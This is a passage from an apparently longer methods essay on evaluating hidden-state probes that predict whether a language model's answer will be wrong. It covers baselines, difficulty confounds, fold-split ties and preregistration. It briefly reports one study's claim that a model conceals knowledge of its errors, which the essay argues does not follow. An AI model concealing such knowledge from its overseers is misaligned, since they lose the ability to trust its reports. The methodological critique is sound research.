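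Braun therefore tested how the probe's accuracy changes across layers. The test gives each layer ℓ a weight *w*, and the weights add up to zero, so subtracting the same baseline score from every layer has no effect. Differences in the text can also produce a pattern across layers. To correct for this, Braun split questions that the model was assumed not to have seen into two groups and trained probes to tell the groups apart. If A is the accuracy in the main comparison and P the accuracy in this placebo comparison, the test statistic is

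T = Σ *w*ℓ (Aℓ − Pℓ)

The permutation test shuffled the labels in the main comparison but left P fixed, although P depended on how Braun had split the questions. Braun repeated the placebo comparison with eight random seeds in each of four audits of models deliberately trained on test questions. The correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution it was tested against. This problem had not appeared in the simulations because the questions there were split using a variable closely tied to the real differences between texts. With real text, Braun had only a rough proxy for those differences.

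One audit initially gave p = 0.0075 for questions that the model had seen seven times. Its ratio was 1.31. If the two sources of variation are independent, including both multiplies the null's standard deviation by √(1 + 1.31²), or about 1.65. A result that was about 2.4 standard deviations above the null's average is then only about 1.5 above it. Braun's calculation, which added random noise of the measured size to the null distribution, gave p = 0.0745.

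Another reason to doubt the original result is that a model that had seen the same questions 50 times gave only p = 0.21, although more repetition should produce a stronger signal. Braun therefore reports no detection. The wider null is approximate, because the main and placebo comparisons share some questions and eight seeds give only a rough estimate of the correction's variability.

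## One experiment scored against several baselines

The fourth version of Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, from November 2026, reports enough baselines to show how a conclusion changes as more are added, which few probing studies do. Kirin asks whether a probe on hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning can predict whether its final answer will be correct. Kirin compares the probe with the model's confidence, measures of question difficulty and several classifiers that use only the text, and reports the comparisons that weakened the original result.

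### The model, the task and the cut

The model is Ouro-RLTT, a looped transformer with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The probe takes the hidden states from layers 24, 36 and 47 on all four passes, averages them over token positions, compresses the averages with PCA and applies a logistic regression.

Each question in the synthetic task, Horizon Logic, gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The questions differ in proof depth, which is roughly the number of inference steps they require. Kirin sampled four answers to each question, so some questions have both correct and incorrect answers.

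In earlier versions of the study, the probe received all the reasoning before the final-answer line, which could already contain the conclusion. For the fourth version, Kirin wrote a detector that flags text such as "the answer is C", a boxed option or a statement that the claim is true, but not lists that merely repeat the options. The probe then received only the first 48 tokens, the longest prefix at which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer. This rule did not depend on whether the answers were correct, so it could not favour the length at which the probe worked best. The probe also can't use the length of the reasoning, because every prefix is equally long.

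The test covers answers that state no option within 48 tokens but later give one that the scoring program can recognize. Kirin fixed the detector and thresholds before generating any data, and the analysis code before looking at the data.

### The first set of questions

The first set has 599 questions. In its held-out part, 412 answers qualified for the test, and 45 of them were wrong. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, while token confidence, measured by the average and minimum log-probability of the 48 tokens, reached 0.515. This comparison alone doesn't show that the hidden states reveal coming errors that the output does not, because the output also includes the words themselves.

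A TF-IDF classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 0.641, well below the probe. Taken alone, this suggests that the text lacks some of the signal. But a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model often used for classification, reached 0.770 on the same text, which suggests that a monitor does not need hidden states. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reached only 0.552. If Kirin had fine-tuned only Qwen, the study could have reported that even a fine-tuned language model could not detect the signal in the text.

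DeBERTa's tie with the probe disappeared after a small change to the labels. The model often keeps writing after it has answered, and the first set's labels used its last answer. When Kirin used the first answer, only 77 of 1,745 labels changed, but DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe rose to 0.777. The drop may be partly due to chance, because the new labels left only 29 wrong answers in the held-out data and Kirin trained each text classifier with a single random seed. On the second set, which used first answers, DeBERTa reached 0.701 and the probe 0.683. A text classifier can therefore match the probe across questions, but it does not do so reliably.

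Researchers who stop at a word-count baseline can end up making a much stronger claim. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-3B after the first step of its reasoning on mathematics problems. The probe reached 0.787, against 0.590 for a word-count classifier trained on that step, and they concluded that the model conceals what it knows about its errors. That conclusion does not follow, because a stronger text classifier might have closed the gap. The classifier was also given only the text of the first step, while the hidden state can carry information about the problem, including its difficulty.

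Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing correct and wrong attempts at the same problem. On the 18 problems where Qwen2.5-3B produced both, the probe's average error score was 0.481 for wrong attempts and 0.278 for correct ones. But this comparison used finished attempts, so it does not show that the signal in the first step reflects more than difficulty.

For the logic questions, difficulty was a serious rival explanation. Proof depth and prompt length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.758 for the probe. From these scores alone, a reader might conclude that the probe mostly detects hard questions. Kirin added the hidden states to a baseline containing token confidence and these two features, and found a gain of 0.073, with a 95% interval that included zero. Kirin ran this check after seeing the original result, then generated new questions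 to test difficulty with a plan fixed in advance.

### The second set of questions

The second set has 1,164 questions, nearly all at proof depth 3 and the rest at depth 4. Kirin labelled each response by its first answer and added six question features to the baseline: the correct option, the proof depth, the prompt length, and the number of variables, facts and rules.

Kirin included the correct option in the control, even though the model is supposed to work it out, because the hidden states contain it. In the first set, Kirin trained a probe to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 wrong answers, this probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17.4% of the time. If the model makes more mistakes on questions whose correct answer is "unknown", a correctness probe could use that to predict errors without detecting how good the reasoning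 was. The control is a reasonable way to rule this out, but a monitor could not use it on a new question.

The held-out test had 735 answers, of which 59 were wrong.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and six question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| Token confidence, question features and hidden states | 0.734 |

The hidden states added 0.153 to token confidence when analysed in the same way as the first set, and 0.053 (interval −0.006 to 0.109) when the baseline also included the question features. Because the PCA error all but removed the baseline features, 0.153 is really the hidden states' score minus the baseline's, so the drop to 0.053 does not mean that two thirds of the signal was difficulty. The same subtraction with the fuller baseline gives 0.002, which leaves the probe almost no advantage by that measure. The gain of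 0.053 suggests that the hidden states and the question features still hold somewhat different information.

Kirin also added the hidden state at the last prompt token to the baseline, to capture what the model had computed about the question before it began to reason. The first 48 tokens of reasoning still added 0.049, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.089. This is modest evidence that the reasoning adds information beyond what was already available from the prompt.

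The plan contained two rules for interpreting the main result. Under the detailed rule, a gain of 0.053 with this interval is "unresolved". The headline rule allows only "beyond difficulty" or "mostly difficulty", and under it the result is "mostly difficulty". "Unresolved" is the better label, because the interval is compatible with both no gain and a gain twice the estimate.

### How the fold split changed the verdict

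Even the detailed verdict depended on something the plan did not specify. Kirin chose the probe's settings by five-fold cross-validation, keeping all answers to a question in the same fold. The code used scikit-learn's *GroupKFold*, in which groups appear in an arbitrary order across the folds, according to its documentation.

By default, the scikit-learn code in *_split.py* sorts the groups from largest to smallest and puts each one into the fold with the fewest examples so far. Here each question is a group of at most four answers, so many groups are the same size. The code does not specify how to order groups of equal size, so two machines can produce different folds from the same data. Setting a random seed has no effect unless the researcher also turns on shuffling.

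Kirin repeated the analysis with 31 random ways of breaking the ties, keeping the data, baseline and decision rules the same. The gain was fairly stable, ranging from 0.052 to 0.064, with the published 0.053 near the bottom of the range. But the interval excluded zero in 16 of the 31 runs, and the headline rule would have given "beyond difficulty" in 12.

### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question eliminates differences in question difficulty. The second set's held-out data contain 73 such pairs, from 43 questions. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. The baseline of token confidence and question features did so in 52%. The question features are identical within a pair, so the baseline could only use token confidence to distinguish the two answers.

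Fold order hardly affected this result, which stayed at 73% to 74% for all 31 tie orders. Kirin later extended the test to all 237 pairs in the second set, scoring each answer with a probe trained without that answer's question. The probe was right on 71% of these pairs and on 68% of the 209 pairs in the first set. Together, these results are good evidence that the probe detects something besides difficulty on this task.

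However, the same information was available in the text. Word counts from the same tokens ranked the correct answer higher in 75% of the 73 held-out pairs and 76% of all 237. DeBERTa reached 72% on the held-out pairs. The within-question test therefore supports the claim that the first 48 tokens contain a signal about correctness, but not that the signal is hidden from someone reading them. On the first set, the probe beat DeBERTa when Kirin used all the pairs, but DeBERTa was slightly ahead on the 57 held-out pairs.

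Kirin also found that the signal is related to how soon the model states its answer. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the incorrect response stated its answer earlier than the correct one. The probe was right in 76% of these pairs and in 52% of the remaining 52. Always choosing the response that states its answer later would be right in 78% of all pairs, more often than the probe. The answers almost always came after the 48-token cut, so neither the probe nor the text classifiers had direct access to the timing. They must have used something in the early tokens that correlates with it.

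Whether timing is a nuisance variable depends on the claim. If the model makes mistakes because it settles on an answer too soon, a probe that detects early settling detects a cause of the errors, and adjusting for timing would be over-control. Timing is a rival explanation if the claim is that hidden states contain an assessment of whether the reasoning is sound. The 52 pairs in which the incorrect answer did not come first are too few to rule out a modest signal unrelated to timing.

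### Mathematics problems and a second checkpoint

Kirin ran similar tests on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. In the first run, 94% of the answers that the scoring program could recognize were correct, which left 21 wrong answers in the held-out data, below the minimum of 30 that Kirin had set in advance. A larger run on 2,000 problems, with a cut at 96 tokens, gave a gain of 0.059 over token confidence and problem features, close to the 0.053 on the logic task and also unresolved. When correct and incorrect answers to the same problem were paired, the probe ranked the correct one higher in 53% of 253 pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance. Timing also barely distinguished correct from incorrect answers on GSM8K. This is consistent with the within-question signal on the logic task coming from timing, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

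The second checkpoint, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, is another version of the same model. On the second set's logic questions, its probe ranked the correct answer higher in 57% of 102 pairs, which again counts as unresolved under the plan. This result is hard to compare with Ouro-RLTT's because only 47% of the Thinking model's responses stated a final answer, and the rule for choosing the cut set it at 32 tokens. In most of the 20 prefixes that Kirin read, the model was still adding invented options to the question's list instead of reasoning about the question.

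A monitor that can wait for several finished answers can use a stronger baseline that includes whether they agree, because answers that agree are usually right. Kirin combined this agreement with the answers' length and confidence and with the question features. Adding the early probe to this baseline did not measurably change how well it identified answers to withhold on either task. The probe still separated correct from incorrect answers when all the samples agreed, with an AUROC of 0.69 on the logic task, but its practical advantage is that its warning comes earlier.

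### What each comparison supports

In the table, "lead" means the probe's AUROC minus the baseline's. The two gains over token confidence alone are effectively leads because of the PCA error. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Data and baseline | Result | Conclusion it supports | When Kirin chose the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set: token confidence | Gain 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) | The probe detects errors that token confidence misses | Before the results |
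| First set: word counts | Lead 0.118 (0.032 to 0.206) | The probe predicts better than word counts do | Apparently before |
| First set: fine-tuned DeBERTa | Lead −0.012 (−0.081 to 0.054) | A text classifier may do as well as the probe | After the results |
| First set: fine-tuned Qwen | Lead 0.206 (0.074 to 0.324) | This text classifier misses much of the signal | After the results |
| First set: token confidence, proof depth, prompt length | Gain 0.073 (−0.014 to 0.162) | Difficulty may explain much of the first result | After the results |
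| Second set: token confidence | Gain 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) | The first result holds on new questions | Before the results |
| Second set: token confidence and question features | Gain 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) | Unresolved whether hidden states add anything across questions | Before the results |
| Second set, same question: chance | 74% of 73 pairs (64% to 83%) | The signal is more than difficulty | Before the results |
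| Second set, same question: word counts | Probe 71%, word counts 76% of 237 pairs | The text carries a signal at least as useful | After the results |
| Second set, same question: answer timing | Probe 76% if the wrong answer comes first, otherwise 52% | The signal follows how early the model answers | After the results |
| GSM8K: token confidence and problem features | Gain 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) | Unresolved | Before the results |
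| Second checkpoint, same question: chance | 57% of 102 pairs (46% to 67%) | Unresolved | Before the results |

Kirin made several of the most damaging comparisons after the results were in. They are less suspect than late comparisons that rescued a claim would be, but Kirin could still have tried other text classifiers or difficulty measures and got different numbers. Kirin reduced this risk for the fine-tuned classifiers by recording every training choice before fitting the first classifier.

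### Few errors and one model family

The number of wrong answers limits all of these tests more than the number of questions does. With 59 wrong answers, each accounts for 1/59 of the AUROC, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom adds about 0.017. Moving three would add 0.051, almost as much as the gain of 0.053 in the second set. The held-out within-question result is based on 43 questions.

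The detector also missed answers written after a bold "Final Answer" heading, which affected 15 answers in the first set's main test. Leaving these out raised the gain over token confidence slightly, from 0.243 to 0.253, so these errors do not explain the original result.

All the evidence comes from one author and one family of looped models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the positive results come from a single checkpoint on one synthetic task. The weights of Ouro-RLTT are not public, so other researchers cannot run the model to collect more errors. Kirin saved the hidden-state features from these tests but keeps them offline because of their size.

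## Fixing the baselines before seeing the results

Kirin planned most of the analysis before looking at the data, but the plan contained two conflicting verdict rules and did not specify how to break ties between folds. Without a plan, a researcher can choose even the baseline after seeing the scores, and readers of the finished paper cannot tell whether that happened.

### How a choice of baseline becomes a choice of conclusion

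Suppose a probe detects wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76. An enthusiast compares it with token confidence (0.60), word counts (0.70) and a fine-tuned text classifier (0.76). The enthusiast then rejects the classifier as an unfair comparison, because it learned from far more text than the probe, and reports a lead of 0.06 over word counts. A sceptic with the same data controls for question length, then topic, then difficulty, stops when the probe's gain over these controls is no longer statistically significant, and reports that the probe only detects difficulty.

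Both researchers can defend their choice of baselines, because weak baselines and over-control are both real mistakes. The problem is that each decided which mistake to worry about after seeing the results.

Choices like these are called researcher degrees of freedom, a term associated with a 2011 psychology paper by Simmons and colleagues. They include when to stop collecting data, which cases to exclude and which outcomes to report. In 2013, Gelman and Loken described a related problem as a garden of forking paths. Even if a researcher runs only one analysis, the actual false-positive rate can be higher than the stated rate if different data would have led to a different, equally reasonable analysis.

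*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) applies these ideas to experiments that use language models as participants. These experiments are cheap to run and allow many design choices, so researchers can easily search for a setup that gives the desired result. This search is harder in experiments on people, which are expensive to run, and in standard benchmarks, which leave few choices.

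Fitting another linear probe to stored hidden states can take seconds. With 32 layers, three token positions, three kinds of probe, five baselines and two metrics, a researcher can choose from 2,880 results.

Vaccaro shows how much such choices can matter with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could select three models that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check.

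### Why correcting for multiple tests is not enough

Suppose a probe is no better than any of five baselines, and a researcher tests it against each of them at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226

or 22.6%. Testing at the 1% level instead brings this down to 4.9%. Tests that share a probe and a set of examples are usually positively correlated, so the uncorrected risk would be somewhat below 22.6%.

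The sceptic faces the opposite risk. If the probe is better than all five baselines, and the five tests are independent and each have an 80% chance of detecting this, the chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A sceptic who rejects the claim after a single failure would reject a true claim about two thirds of the time.

If a probe must pass every test, no correction for false positives is needed. Li and colleagues used this rule to check whether their combined detector, which included hidden states, beat each of its five blocks of other information. If the detector is no better than one of the blocks, it can pass all five tests only if it passes the test against that block, which happens at most 5% of the time.

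A correction for multiple tests deals only with chance, but baselines also differ in what they test. In the earlier constructed example, the same hidden state had a gain of 0.55 over shuffled labels and zero over the model's outputs. Both figures were exact, so more data or a stricter threshold would not change them. A researcher who cited the 0.55 as evidence that a monitor needs hidden states would be wrong, because that claim depends on the gain over the model's outputs. The plan therefore has to specify both the baseline and the claim it will be used to test.

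### What a predeclaration should contain

A predeclaration can be a dated file in a public repository. Preregistration usually means posting it on an independent registry, such as the Open Science Framework. In Vaccaro's template for AI experiments, researchers state the exact model versions, full prompts, exclusion criteria, main outcome and decision rule. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because a prompt picked from fifteen may have been the one that gave the expected result. The number of layers and baselines tried in a probing study matters for the same reason.

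The table shows what a plan might contain for a probe that warns of a wrong answer before the model starts writing.

| What the plan fixes | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Hidden states at the last prompt token improve error prediction for a monitor that already has the prompt and the entropy at that token | Turning a result about monitoring into a claim about what the model computes |
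| Nuisance features and reasons | Prompt length and topic, because both may indicate difficulty | Adding or dropping controls because of their effect on the result |
| Capacity of the baseline model | A logistic regression and a fine-tuned text classifier, using whichever does better on validation data | Reporting only a weak baseline |
| Layer selection | The best layer on validation data | Choosing the layer with the best test score |
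| Folds and seeds | A saved list of the questions in each fold, and the average over 20 seeds | Rerunning the analysis until it gives the desired result |
| Exclusions | Answers that the scoring program cannot read, with their number reported | Dropping inconvenient cases |
| Smallest gain that counts | 0.03 in AUROC | Treating a tiny but statistically significant gain as important |
| Verdict rule | "Supported" if the whole 95% interval is above 0.03, "too small" if it is all below, otherwise "unresolved" | Choosing an interpretation to suit the result |

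The reason for including each nuisance feature shows whether the feature is a rival explanation or part of the signal. Answer timing in Kirin's study could be either, depending on the claim.

A baseline depends on the classifier as well as the features. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, built a text baseline from eleven features of a model's reasoning, such as how often it checks its work or backtracks. Gradient-boosted decision trees predicted correctness from these features better than logistic regression did. A plan that named only the features would have left the researchers free to use the weaker classifier.

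Li and colleagues had a detailed plan for measuring agreement among six responses to each question, but it did not specify what to do if their program could not read one of them. This affected 128 of the 1,746 questions in their multiple-choice analysis of Llama. They used only the readable responses and did not test whether another choice would have changed the gain.

### Margins and verdict rules

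Li and colleagues set their tolerance of 0.02 before the formal analysis accessed the true labels. They originally meant it as a check on the baseline, which combined five blocks of information. Such a combination can predict worse than its best block alone, and hidden states could then appear useful just by making up the loss. The researchers therefore allowed the combined baseline's AUROC to be at most 0.02 below that of any block. As a stricter test of the hidden states, they also required the whole confidence interval for the gain to be above 0.02.

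These rules screened out Qwen's inflated multiple-choice gain of 0.257, which was measured against a baseline that left out token probabilities and repeated samples. The lower end of the gain's interval was 0.227, far above the tolerance, but the result failed the stricter test because the weakened baseline did not pass its own check against the prompt alone. The interval was also wider than 0.04, the limit the researchers had set for adequate precision.

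Subhnil and colleagues trained probes on two sizes of Qwen3 solving hard mathematics problems. Before evaluating the probes, they decided that one would count as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the strongest baseline they tested by at least 0.05 in AUROC, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Their correctness probe scored 0.81 on both models, while the text baseline scored 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model. The probe's lead was statistically significant but smaller than the required margin. Without that margin, the researchers could have reported that the probe clearly beat the baseline on both models.

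The margin applied to the probe's lead, not to the improvement from adding its score to the text features. That improvement was significant, so the result does not rule out a useful contribution from hidden states.

How a study applies its margin can matter as much as the margin itself. The table applies two rules to results from both studies. The estimate rule, which Subhnil and colleagues used, requires the estimate to reach the margin and the interval to exclude zero. The interval rule requires the whole interval to be above the margin. Under this rule, a result is "too small" if the whole interval is below the margin and "unresolved" if the interval includes the margin. The failure-type rows are for a classifier that distinguishes problems beyond the model's ability from problems where a particular step ruined the attempt.

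| Comparison | Result (95% interval) | Margin | Estimate rule | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Qwen, open recall | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) | 0.02 | Fails | Too small |
| Li and colleagues: Qwen, multiple choice | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) | 0.02 | Passes | Unresolved |
| Li and colleagues: Llama, multiple choice | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) | 0.02 | Passes | Passes |
| Subhnil and colleagues: correctness, 8B | About 0.04 (above 0 and below 0.05) | 0.05 | Fails | Too small |
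| Subhnil and colleagues: failure type, 8B | 0.055 (includes 0.05 but not 0) | 0.05 | Passes | Unresolved |
| Subhnil and colleagues: failure type, 4B | 0.049 (includes 0.05 but not 0) | 0.05 | Fails | Unresolved |

Under the estimate rule, the failure-type classifier passes on one model and fails on the other, although the results differ by only 0.006. "Unresolved" describes both results more accurately. Llama's multiple-choice gain is the only result in the table that passes under both rules, and Li and colleagues classify it as outside their confirmatory analysis.

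A fixed margin can also be impossible to reach. Qwen's baseline on open recall had an AUROC of 0.9889, so even a perfect detector could have gained only 0.0111, about half of the 0.02 required. Failing this test does not show whether the hidden states contain much of the information that the baseline lacks. Researchers can plan for this by setting the margin as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, or by giving no verdict if the baseline is too close to a perfect score.

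The margin should also reflect the intended use. An AUROC gain of 0.02 means the detector puts two more of every 100 pairs of wrong and correct answers in the right order. Whether that justifies installing a probe depends on the resources the probe needs and how serious the errors it would catch are. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate their 0.02 margin externally.

### Checking for nuisance information before running the model

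Researchers can also set a limit on how well nuisance variables may predict the label and enforce it while building the dataset. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) did this for probes that predict whether the frames a video model has processed contain the evidence needed to answer a question.

Their choice of negative examples shows why such a check is useful. When they took the "not ready" clips only from before the evidence appeared, a predictor using time alone had an AUROC of 0.950. Taking clips from both before and after the evidence reduced that predictor's AUROC to 0.527. A probe could have done well on the original set just by detecting how far into the video a clip came.

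Before the researchers run a video model, their dataset-building program calculates the AUROC of each listed nuisance variable as a predictor of the label. If any AUROC is below 0.40 or above 0.60, the program stops without writing the dataset. The rule covers both directions because a variable with an AUROC of 0.428 is as informative as one with 0.572. If the program stops, the researchers must change how they sample the clips and may not relax the limit.

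Some variables inevitably predict the label. For example, if a model sees a video from the start up to a given moment, it is more likely to have seen the evidence when that moment is later. The researchers exempt such variables by name and report their scores. In one of these tests, time alone scored 0.633 and the probe scored 0.733.

Another design pairs two questions with two clips, each containing the evidence for only one of the questions. Each clip is labeled "ready" for one question and "not ready" for the other, so the video alone cannot predict the label. The design allows a deviation of up to 0.005, and the measured deviation was exactly zero.

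The check removes much of the temptation to excuse a nuisance variable later, but it covers only the variables the researchers list. It also tests them one at a time, so it can miss weak predictors that are strong when combined. If ten independent, normally distributed variables each had an AUROC of 0.60, just within the limit, a classifier combining them could reach about 0.79. A baseline trained on all the listed variables together would detect this combined effect.

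### Two kinds of failed prediction

In May 2026, a researcher committed predictions about small transformers to a public repository before obtaining the data. The hypothesis was that hidden states contain a feature only if the model needs it to predict the next token. A model following a path through a maze does not need the starting cell for this, so a probe for that cell should score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. The probe scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of 0.15.

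The researcher then revised the hypothesis to allow features that appear directly in the input to persist, and predicted that a running total computed from web server logs would still be absent. That prediction also failed, with a gap of 0.29, or 0.22 after controlling for position in the sequence. The plan had not included this control, even though the total grows with position. Fixing the threshold in advance made it hard to dismiss the first result as a weak trace, but it did not ensure that the plan covered every relevant nuisance variable.

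*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) measured geometry in Gemma 2 2B instead of training a probe. Holonomy is the rotation that a set of directions undergoes when moved around a small closed loop. Richards predicted that it would be larger on planes defined by two features active in the current text than on control planes defined by one active and one inactive feature. The study used a verdict rule with four possible outcomes.

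The prediction would be corroborated if the whole confidence interval was above a 25% increase and falsified if it was all below. If the interval included that threshold, the result would be inconclusive, and if the planes were not comparable, it would be undefined. Richards chose the sample size to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 25%. Richards revised the plan once, before obtaining the experimental data, because the variance used to calculate the sample size came from the wrong point in the network.

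Contrary to expectation, holonomy was about 26% lower on the planes with two active features, and the whole interval for the difference was below zero. A third comparison, which included random planes, was undefined because those planes had too little overlap with the others on a key measure of size. If the plan had not allowed for an undefined result, Richards might have felt pressure to draw a conclusion from an unsuitable comparison.

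The plan did not explain the reversal. The two kinds of plane differed in how strongly the model activated their directions and in how many of their features were active, so meaning was only one possible explanation. In a later check, differences in distortion during movement around the loop accounted for 40% of the variation in the gap between planes. Richards therefore makes no claim about the cause.

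### What preregistration changed in other fields

Psychology adopted preregistration after large projects failed to replicate many published findings. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

The strongest form of preregistration is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the results exist. A disappointing result then cannot prevent publication, and reviewers can object to a weak baseline while there is still time to replace it. Vaccaro cites several studies, including one by Scheel and colleagues from 2021, as evidence that preregistered research tends to report smaller effects and more null results.

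One would expect this if preregistration reduces selective reporting, but these comparisons cannot prove that it does. Researchers who preregister may be more careful to begin with, or may test less likely hypotheses. The results also do not show how large the effect would be in probing, where a researcher can often collect more data easily.

### Objections to predeclaration

A researcher can commit to a bad baseline in advance. Someone who planned to compare a probe only with shuffled labels could follow the plan and still learn almost nothing about nuisance variables. A dated plan shows that the result did not influence the choice of baseline, but the researcher still needs to justify that choice.

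Researchers also frequently depart from their registered plans, often without disclosing it, according to studies from several fields cited in *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026). Some plans are too vague for anyone to tell whether the researchers followed them. For example, "We will control for difficulty" would allow almost any of the difficulty measures used in probing studies.

In a 2013 survey of reviewers for medical journals, only 34.3% had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Cummins and colleagues built RegCheck to make it easier to compare a paper with its plan. The user chooses what to compare, the software finds the relevant passages in both documents, and a language model judges whether they agree. RegCheck shows the passages so that the user can check the judgement.

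A plan's registration date is harder to trust when the data already exist, because a researcher can analyse a public benchmark, write a plan that fits the results and register it the next day. Timestamps in a private code repository do not prevent this, because its owner can change them. Li and colleagues report digital fingerprints of their protocol and data, which can reveal later changes to the files. However, a fingerprint is proof of when a file existed only if someone independent recorded it at the time. Generating new questions after registering the plan or having another person withhold the labels gives better protection.

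In Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose earlier tests and confirm that they have not started collecting data. They could still lie, but a specific false statement is riskier for them than leaving the information out.

Vaccaro argues that when computational experiments are easy to rerun, it is also easier to search for a favourable result. Vaccaro is responding to researchers who argue that such experiments do not need preregistration because anyone can easily rerun them. Publishing the code lets others reproduce the final analysis, but it does not reveal which baselines the researcher tried and dropped.

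A strict plan could also discourage useful exploration. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, argue that most empirical studies of statistical methods are exploratory, even when they look like tests of a hypothesis. They consider both kinds of research essential and ask researchers to say which they are doing. Kirin's late comparisons with text classifiers and answer timing were exploratory, and they revealed weaknesses that the original plan would have missed. Researchers can explore on one set of questions, then write a plan and test the resulting hypothesis on another.

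### Reporting several baselines

The main alternative to choosing one baseline in advance is to report several. When no single baseline is clearly right, Garg recommends a nested sequence, in which each baseline contains all the information in the previous one. The linear probe for black and white beat the weakest of the three Othello baselines by 0.12 and the next by 0.08, but trailed the strongest by 0.06. Readers can see that the conclusion changes when the baseline includes who placed each disc, and can decide whether the baseline should include that information.

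With ideal predictors, adding information to a baseline cannot increase the probe's lead over it. But it can increase the gain from combining the baseline with the hidden state, if the new information is useful only in that combination, as in the example of two coin tosses. With limited data, a larger baseline may even score lower than a smaller one, as in Braun's simulations. A study that reports a nested sequence of baselines should therefore give the baseline, probe and combined scores at every step.

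Some baselines cannot form a sequence. For example, a random network and a text classifier may each contain information the other lacks, so researchers have to report them separately.

A multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, goes further by running every defensible combination of choices. It can show whether a result depends on an arbitrary detail such as the random seed, but researchers still have to decide which combinations to include. If they add ten similar word-count baselines, the probe may outperform the baseline in a larger share of comparisons, though the researchers have learned almost nothing new. Averaging over baselines that test different things is also misleading. If a probe's gain is 0.55 over shuffled labels and zero over the outputs, the average is 0.275, which doesn't describe its gain over either baseline.

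Both methods work well with predeclaration. Garg recommends stating the target and the information available to the baseline before looking at the probe's scores. Vaccaro suggests preregistering the whole multiverse and a rule for summarizing it. A probing study could name one baseline for its main claim, list a nested sequence to report alongside it, and run a multiverse only over choices that do not change the question, such as seeds, fold assignments and equally suitable classifiers.

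The plan would also specify what share of fold assignments must agree. Kirin's interval for the gain over token confidence and question features excluded zero in 16 of 31 fold assignments. If the threshold had been at least 90%, the verdict would have been "unresolved" regardless of which assignment Kirin's computer produced.
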